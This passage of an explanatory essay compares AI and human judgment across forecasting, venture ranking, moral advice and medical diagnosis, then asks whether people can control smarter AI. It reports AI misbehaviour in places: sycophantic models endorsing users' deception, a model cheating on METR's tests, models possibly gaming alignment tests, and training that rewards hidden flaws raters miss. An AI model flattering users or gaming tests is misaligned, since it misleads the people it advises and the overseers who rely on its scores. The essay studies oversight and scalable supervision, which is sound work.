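Because the scores are logarithmic, a 20-point lead on yes-or-no questions means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened. A 0.26-point lead means about 0.26% more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the smaller lead, so it is no evidence that the professionals were better. Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals had been leading AI "by a large margin" every quarter, which was a fair description of early 2025 but not of 2026.

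Individual professionals still outperform individual bots. In the summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Bots do better as a team because pooling cancels some of their separate errors. In the spring, the best bot alone trailed the professional team by 4.5 points, while groups of two to ten bots trailed by around 2 points. Weak bots make a team worse, and in the summer a pool of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points. The team result probably matters more to someone who wants a forecast, since running ten bots is much easier than hiring ten professionals.

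People may still forecast better than bots on some kinds of questions. In the spring, the bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The professionals also did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. All the questions resolved within a few months, so the tournaments provide little evidence about judgment over years.

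In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains why a forecaster who had dismissed AI a year earlier changed position. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, still thinks AI lacks the tacit knowledge of "how things tend to go" that people pick up by living. But people often rely on this knowledge because proper analysis would take too long, and AI needs the shortcut less. For one question, an AI agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville estimates that in half an hour it can do research that would take a person a week. If this is right, AI may be matching people's results without acquiring their tacit knowledge.

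### Picking winners on Kickstarter

Tacit judgment seems more likely to matter in business strategy than in questions about economic statistics. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested people and models on Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public to fund products they hope to make. They chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the models' training ended, and they collected and registered all predictions while the fundraising was still under way, so neither people nor models could have known the results.

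GPT-5 condensed each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words. Each model then read the summaries two at a time, wrote an analysis and predicted which project would raise more money. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 870 comparisons, and its ranking depended on how often each project won. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, each judging three pairs. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without digital help.

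The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the true order, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured how much money an evaluator's top five projects raised, as a share of what the real top five raised:

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
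| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best model clearly beat the managers on rank correlation (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063), which is not surprising with only 30 projects. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects, but only for the models. Most of the strong models did well again, though with slightly lower correlations.

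AI compares less well with people in the last column. The projects raised from $10 to $481,926, so an investor's returns would depend almost entirely on spotting a few big successes. The managers were good at this, though poor at ranking the mediocre projects, which would hardly affect returns. As a crowd, they beat all three experts and roughly matched the better models. The experiment therefore shows that a good model can rank ventures better than a trained investor, but not that AI is better than a crowd of ordinary managers at finding winners.

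Critics of AI in business strategy argue that foresight requires a new theory of how a market could work, which past data can't supply, however much there is. They also say that much of what a good strategist knows comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their task may not have needed either ability. The summaries already described each venture in words, and the outcome came within weeks and depended on consumers rather than on how well the evaluator ran the business afterwards. Still, many people would have called the task a matter of business judgment before they saw the result.

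### Social and moral judgment

Researchers have mostly studied AI's social judgment with tests that psychologists wrote for people. A situational judgment test describes a social situation, lists several responses, and scores answers by how well they match experts' choices. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared five chatbots with 276 people on one such test, and three of the chatbots did significantly better. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% correct on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

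Scores like these show that a model knows what experts consider sensible, but they can't show that its judgment is better than the experts', because the experts supplied the answers. The person who wrote the test has also already decided which facts to mention, whereas in a real office somebody first has to notice, for example, that a colleague has stopped speaking in meetings.

Moral questions may have no agreed answers, so researchers often ask people to rate moral advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, had GPT-4o answer dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in The New York Times. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

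The word "perceived" in that title matters because a rating records how advice strikes a reader who doesn't have to follow it and will never learn how things turned out. Clear, patient and agreeable writing would raise the rating whether or not the advice was good. The result is evidence against the idea that people can readily tell human moral wisdom from a machine's imitation, but it is weak evidence that the machine's advice was better.

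Ratings can reward bad advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, participants who discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. A flattering adviser is less useful because part of an adviser's value comes from standing outside the conflict.

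Consistency is a better test, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. A sound adviser should not change sides when someone rewords the question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But most of them were biased towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording, while people's did not. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Both biases probably came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, since only models that had been through it showed them. If so, they are faults in how these models were trained, not limits of machines in general, and newer models may not share them.

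Raters in Grossmann's test of wisdom reward humility and balance. A language model can produce both on request, and much of its training encourages them, so a high score would be weaker evidence of wisdom in a model than in a person. A model could sound humble and still often be wrong. Johnson and colleagues regard metacognition as the main thing today's AI lacks. The forecasting results count somewhat against that view, because the Brier score penalizes doubt about things that turn out to be true as well as confidence in things that turn out to be false. At least on short-range factual questions, the best AI systems can gauge their own uncertainty reasonably well.

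### Whether a machine can judge at all

Several critics would be unmoved by any of these results, because their arguments concern what AI systems are and not how well they perform.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed when people confided in it. The argument of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has roughly two premises:

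1. Understanding human problems depends on having lived as a human being, with a body, a childhood and other people to need and to lose.
2. A computer has not lived like that, however well it calculates.

Weizenbaum concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. Today's AI does lack the human experience through which people come to understand each other, but there may be other ways to gain that understanding. Oncologists who have never had cancer advise patients by drawing on what thousands of others have reported. A language model has far more such reports, though an oncologist has at least felt some kind of pain and fear. Only the quality of the model's advice can show whether reports alone are enough. Weizenbaum also thought it would be wrong to hand some tasks over even to a competent machine, a moral claim that tests of competence cannot settle.

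In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgment from "reckoning", the calculating that computers do well. On his account, judging means holding one's thinking answerable to the world itself and not merely to one's data about it, which only someone who cares about getting the world right can do. Smith argues that current AI systems care about nothing, so they reckon but do not judge. His argument applies to the kinds of AI that people have built or proposed so far, not to every possible machine.

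Someone who cares about a decision rechecks the facts, looks for contrary evidence and admits mistakes. A system that reliably does these things gets the same benefit, whatever it feels. But Smith's argument suggests that a system without commitment could fail by satisfying the measure of success while ignoring its purpose. AI models do fail this way, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated in METR's tests. People cheat too, and better training might stop models from cheating. Until it does, a model's good record on tests with clear answers is a poor guide to how it will behave where nobody scores its work.

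In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror because it is trained on records of what people have said and done, and so reproduces past patterns, including bad ones. People need practical wisdom most when old patterns have stopped working, she argues, and they develop it through moral experience, by acting among others who hold them to account. AI has no such experience, so it can't provide the wisdom that a new situation calls for. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment made a similar point about forecasting. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, he said that machines are "backward looking by definition" where data is sparse and conditions are changing.

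But people also have only the past to learn from, and AI can go beyond its records. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to repeat. Vallor's argument is harder to answer for values than for facts. Developers can check a new proof by computer and a forecast against what happens, so they can train a model to be original in ways that work. No comparable check exists for a new moral idea. If a model proposed one, people would have to argue about whether it was a moral advance or a mistake. They have the same difficulty with human reformers, though, so this doesn't show that only people can have such ideas.

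Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the most technical version of the case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They start with how a language model writes. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. They picture this as a random walk on a network in which each step follows a path that was common in the training text. They argue that nothing in this procedure distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They also argue that larger models produce more fluent text but still have no beliefs about the world, and that search tools make the text more convincing without adding to what the system knows.

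They then list seven differences between human and machine judgment: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. Grounding, for example, concerns the information the judge receives. A person who hears "say that again and see what happens" also hears the tone and sees the speaker's face, whereas a model with only a transcript may mistake the threat for a neutral remark. They acknowledge that newer models are better at detecting sarcasm and emotion, though in late 2025 the models typically still did worse than people.

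The description of the writing process is accurate, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it leaves out how the model arrives at its probabilities. A weather service also issues probabilities, and they can be well founded or worthless. The Kickstarter predictions show that a model's preferences between ventures can carry information about events after its training ended. Csaszar and colleagues make this point against the view that language models only parrot their training data. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that the new ventures resembled old ones closely enough for pattern completion to succeed. That may be right, but then pattern completion is sometimes enough for better factual judgment than a trained investor's, and we can no longer infer who will decide better from the difference in how the machine works.

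Quattrociocchi and colleagues also warn that chatbots can give users the feeling of knowing something without having evaluated it. This warning doesn't depend on whether machines have beliefs. A search engine returns documents for the reader to weigh, while a chatbot returns a finished answer. The more often the answers are right, the less reason the reader has to practise evaluating them.

Each of the four arguments can be read as a definition or as a prediction. If "judgment requires a stake" (or a body, or a commitment) is a definition, no evidence can refute it, but a hospital could reasonably want the better decisions whatever anyone calls them. If it is a prediction, it means that a system without a stake will make worse decisions, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the experiments on Solomon's paradox, people reasoned less wisely when they had a stake. But a person with something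 to lose has a reason to be careful even when no examiner supplies one, and the cheating model suggests that a system without such a reason can cheat.

### Tests that would tell more

AI systems already match very good human forecasters on questions that have a clear answer within a few months, and the best models can outdo trained investors at ranking ventures from written summaries. For these kinds of factual judgment, the third premise is false or soon will be. We don't yet know whether it holds for several other kinds of judgment, though researchers have a test in mind for some of them.

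Decisions usually depend on conditional forecasts, such as how much crime there will be if a city cuts its police budget, compared with if it doesn't. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they expect a better measurement within months.

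Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about causes. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so its victory predicts a bad economy without causing one. Testing causal judgment properly would require running history twice. The institute instead uses Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. How well skill in a game carries over to real policy is unknown.

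Both human and AI forecasters have failed to predict progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of the year. This shared failure gives people no advantage over AI, but it does suggest that both human and AI forecasts may become unreliable when the world changes quickly, which is when we most need them.

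Good Judgment proposes a continuous public competition in which people and AI update their forecasts as events unfold, over short and long periods, on topics nominated by decision-makers. This would meet most of the company's objections to ForecastBench, but it wouldn't test the ability to notice which questions to ask. Researchers could test that by giving people and AI the same access to a hospital or a company, without a list of questions, and seeing who first reports the problems that later turn out to matter.

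Moral advice needs a different kind of trial. Researchers could randomly assign people in a dispute to an experienced human mediator or an AI, have the adviser hear both sides, and ask both parties six months later how the dispute stands and whether they consider the outcome fair. They could also describe the same dispute to the adviser from each party's point of view and check that the advice doesn't depend on who is telling the story. Doing well on both tests would be evidence that a model has practical wisdom at least as good as most people's. Neither test could establish whose idea of fairness the adviser should apply when the parties disagree about it.

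## When a weaker human judge improves a stronger AI's decisions

An AI that judges better than people on average still makes mistakes, and a person who does worse overall may be right in some of the cases the AI gets wrong. That person can improve the AI's decisions if the errors they correct outweigh the ones they introduce. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Many studies measure only whether people do better with AI than without it, which is a much easier test to pass and doesn't show whether they do better than the AI alone.

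### Averaging two estimates

Suppose an AI and a doctor each estimate how many days a patient will spend in hospital, and the hospital takes a weighted average. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, three numbers determine whether the doctor's estimate helps:

- *a* is the spread (standard deviation) of the AI's errors.
- *h* is the spread of the doctor's errors, which is larger.
- *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

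If the doctor's estimate gets weight *w* and the AI's gets 1 − *w*, the error in the average has a variance of

(1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rah*.

Shifting a little weight from the AI to the doctor removes some of the AI's error, in proportion to *a*², but adds error that the two share, in proportion to *rah*. Giving the doctor positive weight therefore helps only if *rah* is less than *a*², which means *r* must be less than *a*/*h*. The best weight for the doctor is (*a*² − *rah*)/(*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*).

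If the doctor's errors are twice as spread out as the AI's (*a* = 1, *h* = 2), the correlation has to be below 0.5:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the doctor | Change in error variance at that weight | Change with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −20% | +25% |
| 0.3 | about 10% | about −4% | +55% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | +75% |

If the doctor's and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.3, giving the doctor's judgment more than about 21% of the weight makes the average less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital that weighted the two equally would lose far more accuracy than it could gain with the best weighting. As AI improves, the correlation has to be lower for the doctor to help. If the AI's errors halve and the doctor's stay the same, it has to be below 0.25.

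In their Kickstarter experiment, Csaszar and colleagues also tried combining human and AI predictions, and no combination beat the best model.

### Overruling the AI

In most workplaces, the AI recommends a decision and a person accepts or overrules it, rather than the two judgments being averaged. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer catches 60% of its 50 errors, which corrects 30 cases, but also overturns 5% of its 950 right answers, which makes 47 or 48 cases wrong. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 93.3%, even though the reviewer caught most of the errors.

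If the AI's accuracy is *p*, and the reviewer overturns a share *c* of its wrong answers and *f* of its right ones, the review helps only if *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than *fp*. That means more than half of the reviewer's overrulings have to be correct, and in the example only 39% are. For the review to help, that reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 3.2% of the AI's right answers. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the limit for the same reviewer would be about 0.6%.

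This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan, a reviewer who catches missed cancers may be worth having even if overall accuracy falls. In the example, the errors the reviewer corrects would have to be about 1.6 times as bad as the ones the reviewer introduces.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Hedges' *g* gives the size of each difference in standard deviations:

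| Performance of people and AI together | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Same comparison, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| Same comparison, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so the figures mostly reflect people choosing whether to overrule the AI, rather than human and AI judgments being averaged.

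One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI. If so, people are worst at choosing when to overrule an AI on the tasks where it outperforms them.

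Most of the systems in these experiments predate current language models, and the results varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and coded the studies, and had included 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The second result comes from only 54 experiments because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so it probably includes few tests of 2026 models.

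Some experiments find that weaker people improve a stronger AI's answers. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people talking to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself. However, a conversation gives the model several attempts at a question, and the model might have gained something from extra attempts without a person.

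When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to 1,621 people who received AI advice with explanations but could not reply, the benefit was much more limited. These people did better than people without the advice when the AI was right, but worse on every question it got wrong. Being able to question the AI may matter more than being able to read its reasons. Among people who could converse with the AI, those who were better at inferring what information it had also worked with it better, but they were no better at solving problems alone, so the best unaided expert may not be the best person to review an AI.

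### Trials with doctors

The best-known trials are in medicine. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer scored the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it had 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be chance.

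The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers in this trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit, though many people cite the trial as proof that doctors waste good advice. The physicians may have ignored correct suggestions or asked poor questions. Clinicians had also written up the cases beforehand, so the model never had to interview a patient or decide which facts mattered.

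A follow-up with the same cases had better results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's, and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% before using AI. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, which was not significantly different from either group's score. Clinicians using the new procedure gained most of the benefit that physicians in the first trial had missed, but the trial did not show that they added anything to the AI. It also had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the procedure.

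Radiologists had run into similar trouble with AI that reads images. Margondai and colleagues report that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance in a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both were based on the same image. In a later study by Yu and colleagues, AI helped some radiologists and made others worse, with no reliable way to predict which.

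*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is rare. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of language models, and clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone. The review's estimates are very imprecise, and the confidence interval for diagnostic accuracy runs from a twelfth of the unaided clinicians' accuracy to 33 times as much.

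Meanwhile the AI has improved. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a study in *Science* found that OpenAI's 2024 model o1 outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic task, including real emergency cases. An essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 concluded that a physician who corrects a better AI is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, who led the essay, and his three co-authors expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030. Two of the four have financial interests in medical AI. Where the AI is much more accurate than the physician, overruling it is likely to add more errors than it removes, which supports their conclusion. But most of their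 evidence comes from simulated cases, in which the AI is given all the information it needs.

### Following wrong advice and discounting right advice

A reviewer can fail by accepting the AI's wrong answers, which lowers *c* in the condition for overruling, or by rejecting its right ones, which raises *f*.

Experience gives little protection against wrong AI advice. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues review, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, but still by a lot. Training doesn't fully protect people either. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training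 in how to use AI and evaluate its answers, and gave half of them ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) report in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that the wrong recommendations lowered the physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

A more accurate AI can make people less careful. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less thoroughly and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Checking less is a reasonable way to save effort as long as the AI is right, but the reviewer may have stopped checking by the time the AI makes a rare error.

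People also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Highly trained experts show it most strongly. The same person may make both mistakes, overruling the AI on familiar cases out of confidence and following it on difficult ones out of doubt. Telling that person to trust the AI either more or less would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

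Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that the AI cannot influence it. The AI also needs to answer before it sees the clinician's judgment, because it adds nothing as a second opinion if it copies the clinician. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently, but when it could see the clinician's answers, it repeated every one of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases they sampled. When it answered first, it gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in only 3%.

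In that trial, however, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who had to commit to an answer before seeing it. The AI was usually right, so being influenced by it usually helped. Committing first should be more useful where the AI's errors are serious and the clinician has a good chance of spotting them.

Evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but other features of those experiments could account for that. Dividing the work looks more promising, because people and AI did better in the 2026 analysis when they handled different parts of a task. This result is also exploratory, and only three of the 106 experiments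 in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance.

An employer can at least measure the problem. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the AI's answers and counting how many the reviewers catch. The employer would also have to count how many correct answers the reviewers overturn, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

### Computer-assisted chess

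Chess has a longer record of people working with stronger machines. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against entrants who included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were far weaker players than the grandmasters, and probably weaker than their own programs, but they were good at comparing different programs' suggestions and deciding which positions to examine further.

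The advantage did not last. Medical Economics reports that an unaided person last beat a computer in 2005, and that by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. As the programs improved, they made fewer mistakes for a person to correct, and those mistakes became harder to recognise, while people remained just as likely to overrule a good move.

Chess is close to the worst case for a human trying to improve a stronger AI's decisions, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor may know things about a patient that the AI does not, and may have to ask what the patient wants. The history of chess is therefore a good guide to tasks where the AI has all the relevant information, but a poorer guide to other tasks.

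### What people can still add

A weaker human judge can most clearly help when they know something the AI doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954: a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to overrule the formula, however good its record. Meehl also warned that people make too many exceptions because they treat ordinary details as if they were as decisive as a broken leg. And as with the unreliable refrigeration in the vaccination example, someone could often tell the AI about the leg. Human judgment is needed when nobody has thought to record the fact, or when only someone who is there can see that it matters.

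There is also mixed evidence for the idea that people do better than AI on unusual cases because AI learns from past ones. Medical Economics mentions a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. But *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment with three difficult tasks, in which people and AI together did no better than AI alone on examples unlike its training data. A case unfamiliar to the AI may also be unfamiliar to the reviewer.

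Third, people may make different errors from the machine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Four of the models beat the average physician. But when a model failed to list the correct diagnosis among its top five, an individual physician still named it in 30% to 38% of cases. Adding even one physician's answers to a model's improved accuracy.

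This is complementarity from weaker human judges, and the method helps explain it. Software combined lists of diagnoses that physicians and models had made separately, weighting each source by its accuracy on other cases. Neither could influence the other, and nobody had to review an AI's answer or decide when to trust it. However, the models were of the GPT-4 generation, and the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* states that the study covered neither real patients nor treatment. With better models, the best weight for the physicians' lists would be smaller, unless the physicians' errors were also less similar to the models'.

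A hospital can't assume that doctors and AI will fail on different cases. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that tumours that are hard for radiologists to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. They propose that each hospital test its clinicians and the AI separately on the same cases before using the AI. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the AI in 6%, and both in 1.5%, which is about twice the 0.7% expected if their errors were independent.

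Letting the clinician overrule the AI whenever they disagree would raise the error rate in these cases from 7.5% to 9.5%. The clinician would correct four-fifths of the AI's errors but would introduce new ones in the 8% of cases where the AI is right and the clinician is wrong. Amoei and colleagues would instead send disagreements to a second clinician who has not seen either answer. Because the AI is right in 8 of every 14 disagreements, the second clinician would have to settle more than 57% of them correctly to improve on the AI alone. The hospital would also have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, because a new version can be more accurate overall but leave fewer errors that its clinicians can catch.

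## Whether people can control systems more intelligent than themselves

The fourth premise also holds that wisdom will keep people in control of AI. The trials with doctors and other professionals tested whether a person makes a stronger AI's decisions more accurate. But a person can be less accurate than a system and still control it. To control a system, people must be able to set its goals, notice when it departs from them, and stop it.

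### Owners and experts

Optimists point out that people already control others who know far more than they do. The owner of a building firm may employ structural engineers without being able to calculate the load on a beam, and ministers with no training in economics direct treasuries full of economists. The person in charge needs to know what they want, have some way to check the results, and be able to dismiss the expert, but they don't have to be more intelligent. Optimists argue that if this is enough with people, it should be enough with AI.

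Control doesn't require superior intelligence, but owners also rely on conditions they did not create and seldom think about. AI meets only some of those conditions.

Someone who doubts an engineer's calculations can pay another engineer to check them. A user can also have a second AI check the first one's work, and far more cheaply. How much this helps depends on whether the second AI makes different mistakes. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and models from different companies have learned from much the same text, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement between two engineers.

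Experts also have track records. AI has one advantage here, since developers can test a model on thousands of tasks before anyone relies on it. But a new model's record comes largely from those tests rather than from real work, such as a surgeon's operations, and another version replaces the model within months. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

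The law gives experts a further reason to act responsibly. An engineer who signs off a bridge that collapses can lose their licence, lose a great deal of money or go to prison for several years. Nobody knows how to threaten an AI system with comparable penalties. Courts can punish the company that built or used the system, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but the law then affects the AI only through the people who are supposed to control it.

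Finally, experts share many motives with their employers. Even an accountant who steals from the firm doesn't want the building to burn down with everyone inside, so the owner doesn't need a contract to rule that out. Developers try to train similar concerns into AI, and current models often behave as if they had them. It is hard to confirm from behaviour alone that they do, because a system that had only learned what its trainers reward would behave the same way in most tests.

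Developers have powers over AI that no employer has over staff. They can run a model repeatedly from the same starting point, record everything it writes, examine its internal workings and restore an earlier version. These powers may make up for some of the missing conditions, but people have to build and maintain the tools.

Even among people, supervisors sometimes fail to control someone who understands the work better than they do. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, brought down Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, by losing more than £800 million. His superiors in London did not understand the trades, but managers at many sound banks don't understand every trade either. Their worse mistake was to let Leeson run both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so the bank's checks depended on the person they were meant to check. Wiser managers would have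 helped mainly by separating the two jobs.

### When checking is easier than producing

People can sometimes check work that they couldn't do themselves. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication. The person checking doesn't need to trust whoever found the numbers or know how they were found.

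Computer-checked proofs extend this to long chains of reasoning. As with the Riemann hypothesis, Lean checks the steps and people judge only whether the formal statement matches what they meant, so a very long and ingenious proof is no harder to trust than a short, simple one. Optimists would like to divide the work this way everywhere.

This division works in mathematics because people can write down what they want before the proof exists, precisely enough to leave the prover nothing to interpret. Few other tasks allow that. Programmers can prove that a hospital's booking system meets a specification, but the specification would have to include everything the hospital cares about, even things nobody has thought of yet. Most programmers run tests instead, which cover only the cases somebody foresaw. People have to do any checking that software can't, and their time is expensive.

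Advice on strategy and policy is even harder to check. Suppose a government asks an AI whether to raise the retirement age and receives a plan. Officials can check the population figures, but they can't check whether the plan is the best one, because its effects would take decades to appear and nobody would see what would have happened without it. Ministers may also disagree about what counts as success.

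Training can make a model's advice worse when raters miss its flaws. Developers often try to improve advice by having people or other models rate a model's answers, then training it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Suppose one plan is sound, while another reads better but has a hidden flaw. If raters notice the flaw in 60% of comparisons, the sound plan usually wins and training favours plans like it. If the flaw is subtler and they notice it in only 40%, the flawed plan usually wins and training favours flawed plans, though the developer sees ratings rise just as in the first case.

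A model can learn to flatter its judges without intending to deceive them. Training can reinforce flattery when the judges are people, who like flattering answers, but not when the judge is the proof checker Lean, which only tests whether a proof is valid. A more capable model will be better at finding what human judges like.

### Debate between AI systems

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges, often with AI help, supervise systems more capable than themselves. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each system has an incentive to find flaws in the other's argument. Researchers hope that a judge who would never have found a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

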